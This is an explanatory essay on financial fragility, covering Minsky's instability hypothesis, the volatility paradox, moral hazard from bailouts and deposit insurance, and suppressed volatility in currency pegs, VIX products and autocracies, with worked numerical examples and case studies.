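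Even a loss the bank survives can force it to sell most of its assets. Suppose asset values fall by 1% and measured volatility returns to 2%. The bank loses 43 of its equity, and the remaining 57 supports only about 1,225 in assets, so it has to sell about 71% of what it holds. If other banks follow the same rule, they sell at the same time and push prices down further. *The Volatility Paradox* (2017), from the US Office of Financial Research, warned of such reactions among investors who manage risk by recent volatility.

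*Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets* (2026) describes a simulated stock exchange whose results support the link from leverage to large price moves. Where prices were only weakly anchored, raising leverage from zero to its highest setting lowered the tail exponent of returns from 6.5 to 2.3, which means extreme price moves became much more common. The clustering of volatile periods depended on how weak the anchor was rather than on leverage. The simulation uses preset levels of leverage, so it doesn't test whether calm markets raise leverage.

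### The volatility paradox

In *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector* (Brunnermeier and Sannikov, 2014), investors choose their own leverage. These "experts" borrow from households to buy productive capital, such as machines, and keep some wealth as a cushion. They respond to a small loss by paying themselves less, but a large one forces them to sell capital to households, who use it less productively and pay less for it. The lower price reduces every expert's wealth and leads to more sales.

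Risk in the model therefore comes both from outside shocks and from the price swings that forced sales create. When outside risk falls, experts pay themselves more and keep thinner cushions, so the risk from price swings persists even as outside risk almost disappears. Brunnermeier and Sannikov call this the "volatility paradox". In the table, which gives figures from their main example, a crisis is any time when households hold some of the capital.

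| Outside risk | Largest risk from price swings | Average wait for a crisis, in model time | Share of time in crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6% | 24.2 | 14.2% |
| 5% | 6.7% | 31.8 | 6.8% |
| 1% | 6.5% | 26.4 | 3.4% |
| 0.1% | 6.3% | 3.1 | 3.1% |

Lower outside risk makes this economy safer, though by less than someone who ignored leverage would expect, so the word "paradox" overstates the result. Cutting outside risk from 10% to 1% leaves the worst price swings almost unchanged, but the economy spends about a quarter as much time in crisis. Crises arrive much sooner only at very low levels of outside risk, where the share of time spent in crisis hardly changes, so they must also be shorter.

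The model comes closer to the slogan when Brunnermeier and Sannikov let experts insure one another against individual losses. This prevents small failures, because one expert's bad luck no longer leads to default. But borrowing becomes cheaper, experts keep smaller cushions against losses, and the economy as a whole becomes less stable. Brunnermeier and Sannikov add that this insurance is still beneficial if regulation makes experts keep adequate cushions.

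### Learning from good years

The experts in that model know how risky the economy is, but investors in Bhattacharya, Goodhart and colleagues' *A reconsideration of Minsky's financial instability hypothesis* (2015) have to learn this from experience, and good years make them more optimistic. In an earlier version, *Minsky's Financial Instability Hypothesis and the Leverage Cycle* (2011), the chance of a good year is fixed at one of two values, but banks don't know which. They update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

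For example, suppose the chance of a good year is either 90% or 60%, and a bank at first thinks the two equally likely. It then puts the chance of a bad year at 25%. After three good years in a row, it lowers that estimate to 17%, and after five, to 13%.

The bank can choose between two projects. For every 100 invested, the safer one returns 110 in a good year and 95 in a bad year, while the riskier one returns 120 or 50. At first the safer project has the higher expected return, but after three good years the riskier one does. A bank that cares only about expected return then switches, and its loss in a bad year rises from 5% to 50%. More cautious banks would wait longer to switch.

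The same good years make lenders more optimistic too, so they charge less interest even though the bank's projects are riskier. The bank borrows more, and a bad year after a run of good ones causes much more default. Competition speeds up the switch to riskier projects, because banks that want to outperform their rivals switch after fewer good years.

The bank in the example is acting reasonably, because three good years are evidence that bad ones are rare. If the true chance of a good year is 90%, the riskier project is the better choice. The model supports the tail claim, since the bad year does more damage, but not the loss claim, since the bank also earns more in good years. Bhattacharya and colleagues do identify one reason why even rational investors would take too much risk, which is that they ignore how their own defaults raise the cost of borrowing for everyone.

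The 2011 version also found that a simple limit on leverage reduced borrowing but not default, because banks moved money from safer projects to riskier ones. A limit on how far riskier holdings could exceed safer ones, relative to borrowing, worked better.

Borrowing can also grow after good years even if no one's beliefs change. In a model by Datta and Sethi (2023), optimists lend more freely than pessimists. When borrowers repay in full, wealth shifts towards the optimists, who then lend more at lower interest rates.

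### Calm and banking crises since 1800

The broadest test of the hypothesis is *Learning from History* (Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer, 2018). It compares stock prices from 60 countries, going back as far as 1800 for the United States and Britain, with a list of 259 banking crises.

They measured each year's volatility as the standard deviation of 12 monthly returns after inflation. Each year ran from July to June and ended six months before the calendar year in which they looked for a crisis, which kept early signs of trouble out of the measure. They estimated each country's trend using only past data, because investors can't compare today's market with a future one. "Low volatility" means volatility below that trend, so a market can count as calm even if it is more volatile than another country's.

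After taking account of inflation, public debt and other conditions, Danielsson and colleagues found that volatility below its trend predicted banking crises, though the level of volatility did not. For each percentage point by which volatility fell below trend, averaged over the previous five years, the chance of a crisis starting rose by about one percentage point. The average country had a 2.9% chance of a crisis starting in any year, so this is an increase of about a third.

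When Danielsson and colleagues used only the previous year's volatility, the effect was 0.64 points. It peaked at 1.01 points when they used five years of volatility and fell to 0.84 when they used ten. They suggest that optimism and debt need several years to build up, and that after a very long calm people no longer find it unusual.

Low volatility also came before unusually high credit in 37 countries from the 1960s onwards. It came before higher leverage in the financial sector too, but that result is weaker because it uses only 118 observations.

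These findings extend Schularick and Taylor's *Credit Booms Gone Bust* (2012), which studied 14 countries from 1870 to 2008 and found that rapid credit growth made banking crises more likely. Danielsson and colleagues compared credit growth and low volatility by the chance that each ranks a randomly chosen crisis year above a randomly chosen ordinary year, where a coin toss would score 50%. Credit growth scored 72% in Schularick and Taylor's study. On the same sample, but with a different model, low volatility scored 80%, and the two together scored 85%. If low volatility led to crises only through the credit growth that Schularick and Taylor measured, adding it should have improved the score very little.

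The main test measures whether a crisis begins, not how much damage it does. It therefore supports the tail claim in terms of how often crises begin, but it cannot establish the loss claim, which would also require counting what people gained from the extra borrowing. The test also does not separate calm that governments produced by suppressing failures from calm that arose in other ways.

### Does calm cause the borrowing?

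Calm markets and rising debt may have a common cause. Easy credit and confidence in future growth can both steady share prices and encourage borrowing. The Office of Financial Research thought these two factors might explain the low volatility of 2017. In Danielsson and colleagues' data, the calm came first, and low volatility still predicted crises after they controlled for interest rates and for how far credit was above its trend. This makes a common cause less likely but doesn't rule it out, because confidence might steady prices immediately and raise borrowing only years later.

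Datta and Sethi's model suggests another explanation, in which lending grows because repaid loans enrich optimists. The growth would then result from the absence of defaults, which calm share prices merely accompany. The best evidence would come from an event that changed measured volatility without changing economic prospects, but Danielsson and colleagues did not have such a case.

Recent reviews and models have not settled the matter. Stockhammer (2025), in *Two types of Minsky cycles*, reports that there are many theoretical models of Minsky's ideas but only a handful of rigorous studies that provide evidence of the full cycle. Many studies have tested only half of it, usually whether heavy business debt reduces investment. Stockhammer concludes that cycles in business debt seem to fit Minsky's account. Household debt, which was central to the crisis of 2008, seems to follow house prices,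 which rise as buyers expect further rises. If so, household debt depends less on a long calm than on a recent price boom, which need not be calm.

*Sandpile Economics* (2026) combines Minsky's three kinds of finance with the sandpile model but defines the three kinds differently. It divides an industry's interest payments by its cash flow and counts any ratio below 1 as hedge finance. The landlord who owes 1,200 at 6% has a ratio of 0.72 and would count as a hedge borrower, even though the landlord cannot repay the principal. As evidence of a build-up, the paper cites a steady decline from 2000 to 2014 in a geometric measure of the links between industries. But a build-up of this kind should have reversed in the crash of 2008.

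Another recent model, in *Bailouts and Redistribution* (2025), does reproduce the expected sequence. Before crises in the model, investors expect high productivity to continue and borrow more, and their leverage magnifies the losses. The simulation shows that the hypothesis is coherent, but it is not evidence that real investors behave this way.

*Tackling the volatility paradox* uses data on firms in more than 50 countries over three decades to measure how long one firm's losses continue to raise risk in the rest of the financial system. That period became shorter before crises and during stock market booms, and longer once a crisis was under way, as the theory predicts. The measure may help to detect fragility, though it doesn't show that calm caused the fragility.

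### Calm without a crisis, and crises without calm

The clearest counterexample is the Bretton Woods era, from the late 1940s to the early 1970s, when governments fixed exchange rates, regulated finance tightly and restricted the flow of money between countries. Share prices were much calmer than between the wars, yet Danielsson and colleagues list only one banking crisis between 1949 and 1972, in Uruguay in 1971. In an LSE article about an earlier version of their study, they report that the link between volatility and crises weakened significantly in this period. Calm may be dangerous only where banks can respond by borrowing and lending more.

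They also found no significant link before the First World War, even though the decades after 1873 had the lowest volatility in the data and several banking panics. Few people owned shares then, and most banks were partnerships whose owners had more to lose. In 24 richer countries, they found no link between 1967 and 2006 with either of two lists of crises, but they did find a link over the full period.

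Many crises did not follow a calm period. Danielsson and colleagues grouped the crises into 48 episodes, and volatility had averaged above its trend in the five years before at least 20 of them. These include the Latin American debt crisis, the Scandinavian crises around 1990 and Japan's crisis of 1992. Across all 48 episodes, prior volatility averaged 0.53 points below trend, but without Argentina in 1989 and 1995, Indonesia in 1994 and Mexico in 1994, the average would be about 0.15 points below. Some of these markets may have been calm only compared with their own turbulent past.

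Bordo (2017) likewise argues that financial crises have had many causes. Among crises that came with serious recessions, Bordo finds that only those of 1929–33 and 2007–08 stand out as following a credit-driven boom in asset prices. Bordo attributes the first mainly to the gold standard and Federal Reserve mistakes. Even the 2008 crisis may not fit Minsky's account neatly. Palley, in *The Limits of Minsky's Financial Instability Hypothesis*, sees the financial processes Minsky described as one part of a wider failure of the economy's growth model.

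Credit booms can also end well. Richter, Schularick and Wachtel point out that some are responses to real improvements in the economy, so a policy that dampens every boom would prevent some crises but also reduce growth and jobs.

### Predicting when a crisis will come

Low volatility is a poor guide to timing because banking crises are rare. Its score across all 60 countries was 76%. An alarm with that score might go off before about 69% of crises and in about 31% of other years. In 1,000 country-years with 29 crises, it would give 20 correct warnings and about 300 false ones. Only about 6% of alarms would come before a crisis in the following year, so an investor who sold everything at each alarm would usually be wrong. The alarm would still be useful to a regulator deciding how much equity banks should hold, because a crisis is almost five times as likely after an alarm as after no alarm.

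Combining several signs makes crises easier to predict over longer periods. Harvard Magazine reports that researchers at Harvard Business School found that when credit and asset prices had both grown rapidly for three years, a crisis followed within three years in 40% of cases, compared with 7% otherwise. Most of these booms still did not lead to a crisis in that time.

Rising volatility is not a reliable warning of a crisis. Danielsson and colleagues warn in *Low risk as a predictor of financial crises* (2018), a summary of their work, that by the time volatility peaks it is too late to act. In *Volatility Patterns as Bubble/Crash Indicators*, LeCompte describes a study of 40 market bubbles in which about two thirds ended while volatility was low.

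Minsky's theory does not predict when a crash will happen. Stockhammer notes that Minsky was unclear about what ends a boom, attributing it in some places to central banks raising interest rates to curb inflation and in others to commercial banks becoming worried about their customers' debts. If central banks end booms, predicting a crash requires forecasting their decisions as well as measuring debt.

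The calm of 2017 shows how hard it is to test the hypothesis on a single case. Volatility in some markets was close to its lowest on record that year, and the Office of Financial Research found that some large investors were raising their leverage. Investors panicked in March 2020, but a pandemic triggered the panic. Several American regional banks failed in 2023 after steep rises in interest rates. Their failure resembled Minsky's sequence but came six years after the calm. Without a deadline and a definition of "crisis" fixed in advance, supporters and critics of the hypothesis could disagree about whether either event confirmed it.

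## Bailouts, central bank support and moral hazard

Moral hazard is the extra risk that people take because someone else will bear part of the loss. A banker may take that risk even when he knows the odds exactly, whereas Minsky's borrowers take on too much debt because good years have changed their view of what is safe.

In banking, the public often bears the risk through one of three backstops. Deposit insurance repays customers, up to a limit, if their bank fails. A lender of last resort, usually the central bank, lends to banks that cannot borrow elsewhere. A bailout is money that keeps a failing firm open or spares its creditors a loss. All three are forms of suppression because they can keep trouble at one bank from spreading.

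### How a run can destroy a sound bank

*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) makes the standard case for a backstop. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) illustrates it with 100 people who each deposit $1 in a bank. The bank invests the $100 in projects that double the money after two years but pay back just the original $100 if the bank ends them after one. Each depositor can take out $1.28 after one year or $1.81 after two.

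If only the 25 people who need their money early withdraw it, the bank ends $32 worth of projects to pay them. The other $68 grows to $136, or $1.81 for each of the 75 people who waited. But if depositors expect more than 56 people to withdraw early, they expect less than $1.28 from waiting, so they withdraw too. The bank runs out of money at about the 78th person in the queue.

Although this bank made no bad loans, the run cuts what depositors receive from $168 to $100 because it ends good projects early. Almost anything could start the run, even a newspaper story that many depositors know to be false but think others will act on.

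Deposit insurance removes depositors' reason to run on a bank. In Diamond and Dybvig's model, the promise costs nothing as long as everyone believes it, because nobody needs to claim on it. They argue that a government is well placed to make such a promise because it can raise taxes, while a private insurer can pay only from its reserves.

Diamond and Dybvig's model leaves out moral hazard because the bank in it cannot choose risky projects. They acknowledged this and thought deposit insurance would probably have to come with regulation.

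### A gamble that pays only the owners

Suppose a bank has assets of 100, of which insured depositors supplied 95 and the owners 5. It can make safe loans and end the year with 100, or gamble on risky loans and end with either 110 or 80, with equal probability.

| Choice | Assets at year's end | Owners receive | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe loans | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| Gamble succeeds | 110 | 15 | 0 |
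| Gamble fails | 80 | 0 | 15 |
| Gamble, on average | 95 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The gamble destroys 5 of value on average, but the owners expect to make 7.5 from it instead of 5. They keep the whole gain if it succeeds and cannot lose more than they put in.

Uninsured depositors who could see the gamble would demand 110 if it succeeded, to make up for getting only 80 if it failed. That would leave the owners with nothing either way, so they would choose the safe loans. Insured depositors have no reason to demand more. If depositors couldn't see the gamble, though, the owners might take it even without insurance.

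Owners with more to lose are more careful. In this example, the safe loans are better for them if they have more than 10 of their own money in the bank, or if staying in business would bring them more than 5 in future profits. Economists call these future profits the bank's charter value, and a guarantee can raise it by letting the bank borrow cheaply. Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2010) point out in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* that theory alone therefore cannot settle whether guarantees make banks more reckless.

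### Failing together

A government might try to limit moral hazard by letting single banks fail and helping only when many are in trouble. Diamond and Dybvig warned that banks would still have a perverse incentive to take risks. *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) shows that such a policy also encourages banks to take the same risks as one another.

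In their model, banks can expand faster by relying on short-term debt, but they then need new money in a crisis. Suppose a bank needs 100 to keep its projects going and can promise lenders 95 a year later. If the interest rate after inflation is zero, it can borrow 95 and needs 5 in cash. If the central bank cuts the rate to −5%, it can borrow the full 100. A bank that expects the cut has no reason to hold the cash.

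Cutting rates also does harm, because it helps firms with worthless projects to borrow. The harm is roughly the same however many banks are in trouble, so the central bank cuts rates only when many are. A bank that takes risks while others are careful therefore gets no help, but when the others take risks, a careful bank gives up profit and gains little, because the central bank will rescue the others anyway.

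Suppose there are ten banks, each with a 10% chance of failing each year, and the government rescues them only if at least four fail together. If the banks fail independently, between one and three fail in about 64% of years, and four or more fail in about 1.3%. But owners whose bank fails alone get no rescue, so they would rather take the same risk as everyone else. If all ten banks hold the same assets, they all fail together in 10% of years, and none fail in the other 90%.

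The tail claim is then true, even though an average of one bank still fails each year. Total losses before any rescue rise only if ten failures at once do more than ten times the harm of one. That is plausible, because when one bank fails, the other nine can take on its customers.

A promise never to rescue banks would solve the problem if banks believed it, but in a crisis the central bank does less harm by breaking the promise. Farhi and Tirole therefore recommend limiting short-term debt or requiring banks to hold more cash and similar assets. Breaking up large banks would not help in their model, because many small banks with the same exposure would lead to the same rescue.

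### Guarantees and rescues in Germany

Governments often introduce guarantees during a crisis, so the effects of the guarantee are hard to separate from those of the crisis. Germany provides a cleaner test because its savings banks were in no particular trouble when they lost a state guarantee in 2001, after a legal challenge under European subsidy rules. Gropp and colleagues examined lending by 452 savings banks from 1996 to 2006, using the accounts of about 88,000 business customers.

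After the change, the average borrower scored 7.5% higher on a standard measure of financial health. The average loan was 17% smaller, and borrowers paid about half a percentage point more in interest. The savings banks that had lent to the riskiest customers changed the most. Meanwhile, a control group of 877 other German banks, which the guarantee had never covered, became riskier.

The comparison with other banks may exaggerate the benefit. If customers whom the savings banks turned away borrowed from the other banks instead, some of the risk only moved to those banks. The guarantee still covered most new debts until 2005, so for much of the study the banks were reacting to its approaching end.

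*Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline* reaches the opposite conclusion about the same reform. It attributes the savings banks' higher borrowing costs to the large regional banks in their network, which had also lost their guarantees and passed on the expense. The higher costs reduced the savings banks' charter value, and they took more risk. Even in this unusually clean case, researchers disagree about the direction of the effect.

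Dam and Koetter (2012), in *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, studied whether German banks of all kinds took more risk between 1995 and 2006 when they had more reason to expect a rescue. They estimated each bank's chance of rescue partly from regional political factors, which should affect rescues but not directly affect how much risk a bank takes. Simply comparing rescued banks with others would have been misleading, because only banks already in trouble need rescuing. An increase of two standard deviations in the expected chance of rescue raised the probability of distress from 6.6% to 9.4%.

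This measure of bank distress counts only banks that receive new capital or have to merge with a healthier bank. Regions where officials step in early may therefore record more distress even if their banks are no riskier.

An earlier version, *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard* (2011), also tested whether supervisors could weaken the effect. Measures aimed directly at managers, such as dismissing them, weakened it, and penalties helped somewhat, but warnings made no difference.

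Rescues can also make lenders less careful. Hett and Schmidt found that investors in US financial firms responded less to each firm's own risks after the rescue of Bear Stearns in March 2008, and hardly at all after Lehman Brothers failed that September. Lehman's failure could have made investors more careful, but the government rescued the insurer AIG the next day and many banks soon afterwards.

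### The record of deposit insurance

About 9,000 US banks failed between 1930 and 1933. According to Diamond and Dybvig, the Federal Reserve misused its discretion by lending too little to banks in trouble. They think runs caused much of the Great Depression's damage by forcing banks to call in loans. The economists Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz also blamed the runs, but mainly for shrinking the money supply.

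Only nine insured banks failed in 1934, the first year of federal deposit insurance. In March 1933 the government had also closed every bank and reopened only those it judged sound, and it then put public capital into thousands of them. But bank failures stayed rare for decades, which is hard to explain by these emergency measures alone.

Deposit insurance later proved costly among savings and loan associations, which specialized in home loans. High interest rates around 1980 left many of them with little or no equity. Regulators loosened the rules and let these associations stay open, so their owners had little to lose by taking big risks. More than 1,000 failed between 1986 and 1995, costing taxpayers about $124 billion, but there was no nationwide run like those of the 1930s.

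Evidence from other countries is less favourable to deposit insurance. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2002), cited by Gropp and colleagues, found that explicit deposit insurance made banking crises more likely. Petriconi reports in lecture notes that the harm is greater where institutions are weak and where insurance covers larger deposits.

Such comparisons can mislead, because governments may introduce insurance when their banks already look weak. This could have happened often, since the Cato Institute reports that the number of countries with explicit schemes rose from 20 to 87 in the two decades after Diamond and Dybvig's paper. Gropp and colleagues also cite studies in which other forms of government support had no effect on stability or improved it.

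In the two numerical examples above, the run destroyed about 40% of what the bank would have paid out, and the gamble destroyed 5% of the bank's assets on average. Suppose a guarantee prevents runs that would each cost 40 but leads the bank to take a gamble that costs 5 every year. The guarantee reduces total losses if runs would otherwise happen more than once every eight years. If regulators also prevent the gamble, the guarantee reduces losses however rare runs are.

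### The "Fed put"

Central banks can also support markets without rescuing any particular firm. Investors use the term "Fed put" for their belief that the Federal Reserve will step in if share prices fall far enough. The term refers to a put option, which limits an investor's losses by giving the right to sell at a set price. *How low is the 'Fed put'?* (McGeever, 2025) traces the idea to Alan Greenspan's time as Fed chair, from 1987 to 2006.

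Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen (2020), in *The Economics of the Fed Put*, found that the Fed has tended to cut interest rates after share prices fall, but not to raise them after share prices rise. NBER's summary of their work, *Why Does the Federal Reserve React to Market Downturns?* (2020), reports that a 10% fall has predicted a cut of 0.32 percentage points at the next meeting and 1.27 points after a year.

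The minutes of Fed meetings suggest that officials worried mainly that shareholders who lost money would spend less. The Fed also lowered its growth forecasts by about as much as private forecasters did, which suggests that it was responding to the economic outlook rather than trying to protect investors.

Support can encourage risk-taking whatever its purpose. If the Fed put makes markets seem safer, investors may borrow more. Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen found that only broker-dealers, which trade securities for themselves and their clients, increased their leverage as expected volatility fell, and only until the 2008 crisis. The study did not find this pattern among households or in the financial sector as a whole. The test is indirect because volatility changes for many reasons besides the Fed.

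Worries about moral hazard seem to have had little influence on the Fed's decisions. Of 2,102 votes its policymakers cast between 1994 and 2018, only 25 were dissents that expressed concern about low rates encouraging risk-taking.

Investors also cannot rely on the Fed put when inflation is high. In May 2022, months into a fall in share prices, the Fed raised rates by half a percentage point, its largest increase in over two decades, according to the economics blog Noahpinion. In a model by Chen and Phelan, a Fed put can improve outcomes only if missing the inflation target does little enough harm.

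### The bank failures of March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023. It had taken large deposits from technology firms and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, mostly because they exceeded the $250,000 insurance limit. On March 9, depositors withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of the total, and they tried to withdraw another $100 billion the next day.

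Signature Bank failed two days later. The government promised to repay all depositors at both banks, and the Federal Reserve offered to lend to other banks against their bonds at face value, even if the bonds' market price had fallen. Shareholders were not protected, and senior managers lost their jobs.

Diamond and Dybvig had warned 40 years earlier that if banks expected a joint rescue, they would all take on interest-rate risk. At the end of 2022, US banks had about $620 billion in unrealized losses on their bonds and similar securities. These losses are consistent with that warning but do not show that banks were counting on a rescue. Deposits had poured in during the pandemic, when interest rates were very low, and many bankers may have misjudged how far rates would rise.

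The run also shows the limits of relying on depositors to restrain a bank. Silicon Valley Bank's uninsured depositors had good reason to watch it closely, and its accounts had shown large bond losses for months. But most did nothing until the last two days, when it was too late to restrain the bank and their withdrawals could only make it fail.

In April 2023, the Federal Reserve published a review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The review blamed the bank's managers, but also looser rules for banks of its size and supervisors who had found serious problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. This is consistent with Dam and Koetter's finding that warnings did not reduce moral hazard.

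In 2025, Senators Bill Hagerty and Angela Alsobrooks proposed raising the deposit insurance limit to $10 million for some accounts that pay no interest, which businesses often use for payroll. That would make a run like the one in 2023 less likely, but it would also give more depositors a reason to ignore what their bank was doing, leaving more of the monitoring to supervisors. In November 2025, the Federal Reserve released new principles under which its examiners are to concentrate on material financial risks. Silicon Valley Bank's exposure to interest rates was such a risk, and supervisors had known about it, so a sharper focus would help only if they also acted sooner.

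## Suppressed volatility in currencies, markets and political regimes

Besides rescuing banks, governments suppress price movements, most openly when a central bank fixes an exchange rate, and some also suppress political dissent. In *The Black Swan of Cairo*, published soon after the Egyptian president Hosni Mubarak fell in 2011, Nassim Taleb, who wrote the paper on fragility with Douady, and the political economist Mark Blyth argued that both kinds of control backfire for the same reason. In *The Calm Before the Storm* (2015), Taleb and Gregory Treverton, then chair of the US National Intelligence Council, turned the argument into a method for rating countries.

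### The argument

Taleb and Blyth's argument starts with the information that volatility provides. When a price rises, people learn that something is scarce, and when a crowd protests, a government learns who is angry. If an authority prevents the price rise or the protest, nobody learns these things. They blame this for the CIA's failure to foresee Egypt's revolution, since even the revolutionaries didn't know how strong they were.

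They also assume that suppressing change leaves its cause in place, as a price ceiling leaves a shortage and a ban on protest leaves a grievance. The change then comes all at once and does more harm than many small changes would have done. According to Taleb and Blyth, the harm is greater the longer the change is delayed.

Volatility is artificially suppressed when someone holds down movement while the forces behind it persist. In real calm, those forces are weak or have some other outlet, but the two situations can look identical from outside. Taleb and Blyth compare an observer who trusts suppressed volatility to a turkey that a farmer has fed for 1,000 days. A long calm is fair evidence that not much is wrong, unless someone is holding things still.

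### What a fixed exchange rate stores up

Suppose a currency left alone would move about 2% a month, up or down at random. Some moves cancel others, so after n months it has typically moved by 2% × √n, which is 12.6% after 40 months. If a central bank fixes the rate for those 40 months and then lets it float, traders face one move of about 12.6% instead of forty of about 2%.

The effect on total harm depends on how harm grows with the size of a move:

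| Harm from one move | Harm from one jump after 40 months, compared with 40 monthly moves |
|---|---|
| Proportional to its size | About a sixth |
| Proportional to its square | The same, on average |
| Proportional to its cube | About six times |

Taleb and Treverton point out that a $30 fall in the oil price hurts Saudi Arabia more than twice as much as a $15 fall. That would not be enough to establish the loss claim in this example, because harm has to grow faster than the square of the move.

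The example also assumes that the pressure never fades. If a passing panic caused the pressure, the gap closes by itself and the bank can end the peg at little cost.

### The Swiss franc, 2011 to 2015

Investors bought Swiss francs for safety during the financial crisis and the European debt crisis. The euro fell from 1.67 francs in 2007 to 1.007 in August 2011, according to *Currency target zone modeling* (2015). The strong franc made Swiss exports expensive. On September 6, 2011, the Swiss National Bank announced that it would not let the euro fall below 1.20 francs and promised to buy foreign currency "in unlimited quantities", as quoted in *On the Singular Control of Exchange Rates* (2017). The bank could promise this because it paid with francs it created, whereas a central bank that props up a weak currency has to spend its limited foreign reserves.

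The euro rose from about 1.11 francs to above 1.20 that day. Traders then had little reason to bet on a lower rate, because they knew a buyer was waiting at 1.20. Economists call the resulting calm the "honeymoon effect".

The Swiss National Bank dropped its cap on the franc, set at 1.20 francs per euro, without warning on January 15, 2015. In *The rationale for discontinuing the minimum exchange rate and lowering interest rates*, its chairman, Thomas Jordan (2015), explained that the franc had become less overvalued because it had fallen against the dollar along with the euro. *1.20 No Longer* records that a month before the cap was dropped, Jordan had called defending it "absolutely necessary".

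Finance Magnates' *The Bank of England’s study of the SNB crisis* reports that the Swiss National Bank began withdrawing its orders seconds before the announcement. Other traders took 44 seconds to react strongly, and then offers to buy euros disappeared. It attributes about three quarters of the franc's rise over the first 20 minutes to major banks' trading programs. The franc rose 40% against the euro within half an hour, then lost much of that gain, according to *Currency manager calls for Swiss franc liquidity inquest*.

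Some of that jump came from a shortage of willing traders rather than from stored pressure. *Judgement Day* (Breedon, Chen and colleagues, 2018) found that computer trading programs made the market work less well after the announcement. The programs offered to trade less than usual, and at worse prices.

*Recovering Risk-Neutral Moments from Options* (2026) reports that the euro fell from 1.20 to 0.97 francs. The first 9 centimes of that fall returned the euro to its price just before the cap. The rest, from 1.11 to 0.97, was a fall of about 13%, roughly what random monthly moves of 2% would typically produce over the just over forty months that the cap lasted. So there is no sign that the cap made the franc's eventual rise larger, but it did concentrate the rise in a single morning.

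The tail claim is plainly true for daily moves. *On the short term stability of financial ARCH price processes* (2021) compares each day's move in the dollar–franc rate with the size expected from recent volatility. The move on January 15 was 44.5 times the expected size. When moves are measured this way, that day accounts for about 14% of the total variance in a record of 12,397 trading days starting in 1972.

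Whether the cap made losses larger is harder to judge. Swiss blue-chip shares lost about $100 billion in value that day, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss National Bank scraps exchange rate ceiling*, and some currency brokers had large losses because their clients had bet with borrowed money. A client who put up 3 francs to hold 100 francs' worth of euros lost 19 francs and owed the broker 16. But Jordan said the cap had protected the economy from serious harm and given firms time to adjust. The exchange rate had also moved sharply without a cap. The euro lost 40% of its value against the franc between 2007 and August 2011.

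### The bets on calm that failed in February 2018

The VIX is an index that uses option prices to measure how volatile investors expect US shares to be over the next month. Two popular products, XIV and SVXY, let people bet that it would fall. They were designed to return the opposite of each day's percentage change in VIX futures, which are contracts on the index's future level. Business Insider's *The stock market's best trade of 2017 has become its worst enemy* (2018) reports that both gained almost 200% in 2017, a very calm year.

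Suppose such a fund has assets of 100 and a bet of 100 against the futures, which then rise 10%. The fund loses 10, leaving assets of 90, while its bet grows to 110. To bring the bet back to 90, it has to buy 20 of futures before the day ends. A fund that also starts with assets of 100 but promises twice the futures' gain has to buy 20 as well. Its assets have grown to 120, so it needs 240 of futures but holds only 220. After a rise, funds that bet in opposite directions therefore all buy at about the same time.

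Their buying pushes the price up further, which forces them to buy more. If each dollar of buying raises the price enough to require another 50 cents of buying, the original rise doubles. At 80 cents it grows fivefold, and at a dollar it has no limit. The danger therefore depends on how large the funds are compared with the market they trade in.

*The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (2018), from the Bank for International Settlements, reports that the main funds of this type held only about $4 billion at the end of 2017. But the market for VIX futures was small too. On February 5, 2018, US shares fell 4%. Traders who knew that the funds would have to buy began bidding up futures at about 3:30 p.m. In one minute, at 4:08 p.m., traders exchanged 115,862 contracts, about a quarter of the whole market. The VIX closed at 37.32, up from 17.31, according to Option Strategist's *XIV*.

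Both products lost more than 90% of their value. XIV's issuer closed it under a clause that applied after a one-day loss of 80%. Someone who put $100 into either product at the start of 2017 would have had almost $300 by the end of the year and less than $30 after the crash.

This is a weaker example of suppressed volatility than the franc, because no authority had held the VIX down. BIS estimates that the index rose far more than expectations of future volatility did, so most of the jump came from the market for volatility itself. Calm had attracted money into the products, much as a levee attracts houses, and their design then amplified the jump. The damage was also contained. *Is the tail wagging the dog?* (Maizels, 2018) notes that volatility in interest rates and currencies moved much less.

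### Telling artificial calm from real calm

Past prices would not have revealed the danger in either case. Option prices can reflect expectations about the future, but *Recovering Risk-Neutral Moments from Options* treats the Swiss promise as a kind of free insurance, which made options against a fall in the euro cheaper. Their low price showed that traders believed the bank, but traders could still be hurt if the bank broke its promise.

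The fragility of the volatility products was easier to see because their rules for buying and selling were public. Critics had warned about the products in 2017, and *Vega volumes triple on Vix spike* reports that small investors kept buying them anyway. According to a study summarized by the CFA Institute, publishing each issuer's market share would have shown how concentrated the market was becoming. An investor could have used that share and the rebalancing rule to estimate how much the funds would have to buy after a bad day.

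The obvious measure of pressure on an exchange rate is how much the central bank has to intervene. The Swiss National Bank bought 188 billion francs' worth of foreign currency in 2012, none in 2013, and some again in late 2014. An observer at the end of 2013 could reasonably have concluded that the pressure had gone.

A central bank could also loosen a currency cap in small steps and watch the effects. But if it announces that the cap will end, traders have a strong reason to bet on the change immediately.

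Many fixed rates never end in a jump. Denmark has kept its krone in a narrow band against the euro since 1999. Lithuania fixed its currency at 3.4528 to the euro in 2002 and adopted the euro at that rate in 2015. But the strain can appear in economic output instead of the exchange rate. Latvia kept its fixed rate through the financial crisis while its economy shrank by about a fifth.

### Calm autocracies and turbulent democracies

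Taleb and Treverton's main political comparison is between Syria and Lebanon. Syria looked stable under four decades of rule by the Assad family, then fell into civil war in 2011. Lebanon had endured a long civil war and repeated crises, yet it withstood the Syrian war. Taleb and Treverton also praise Italy, where 14 prime ministerial terms in 25 years let voters change course often and in small steps. They list five sources of fragility: centralized government, an undiversified economy, heavy debt, little political change, and no recent record of surviving a major shock.

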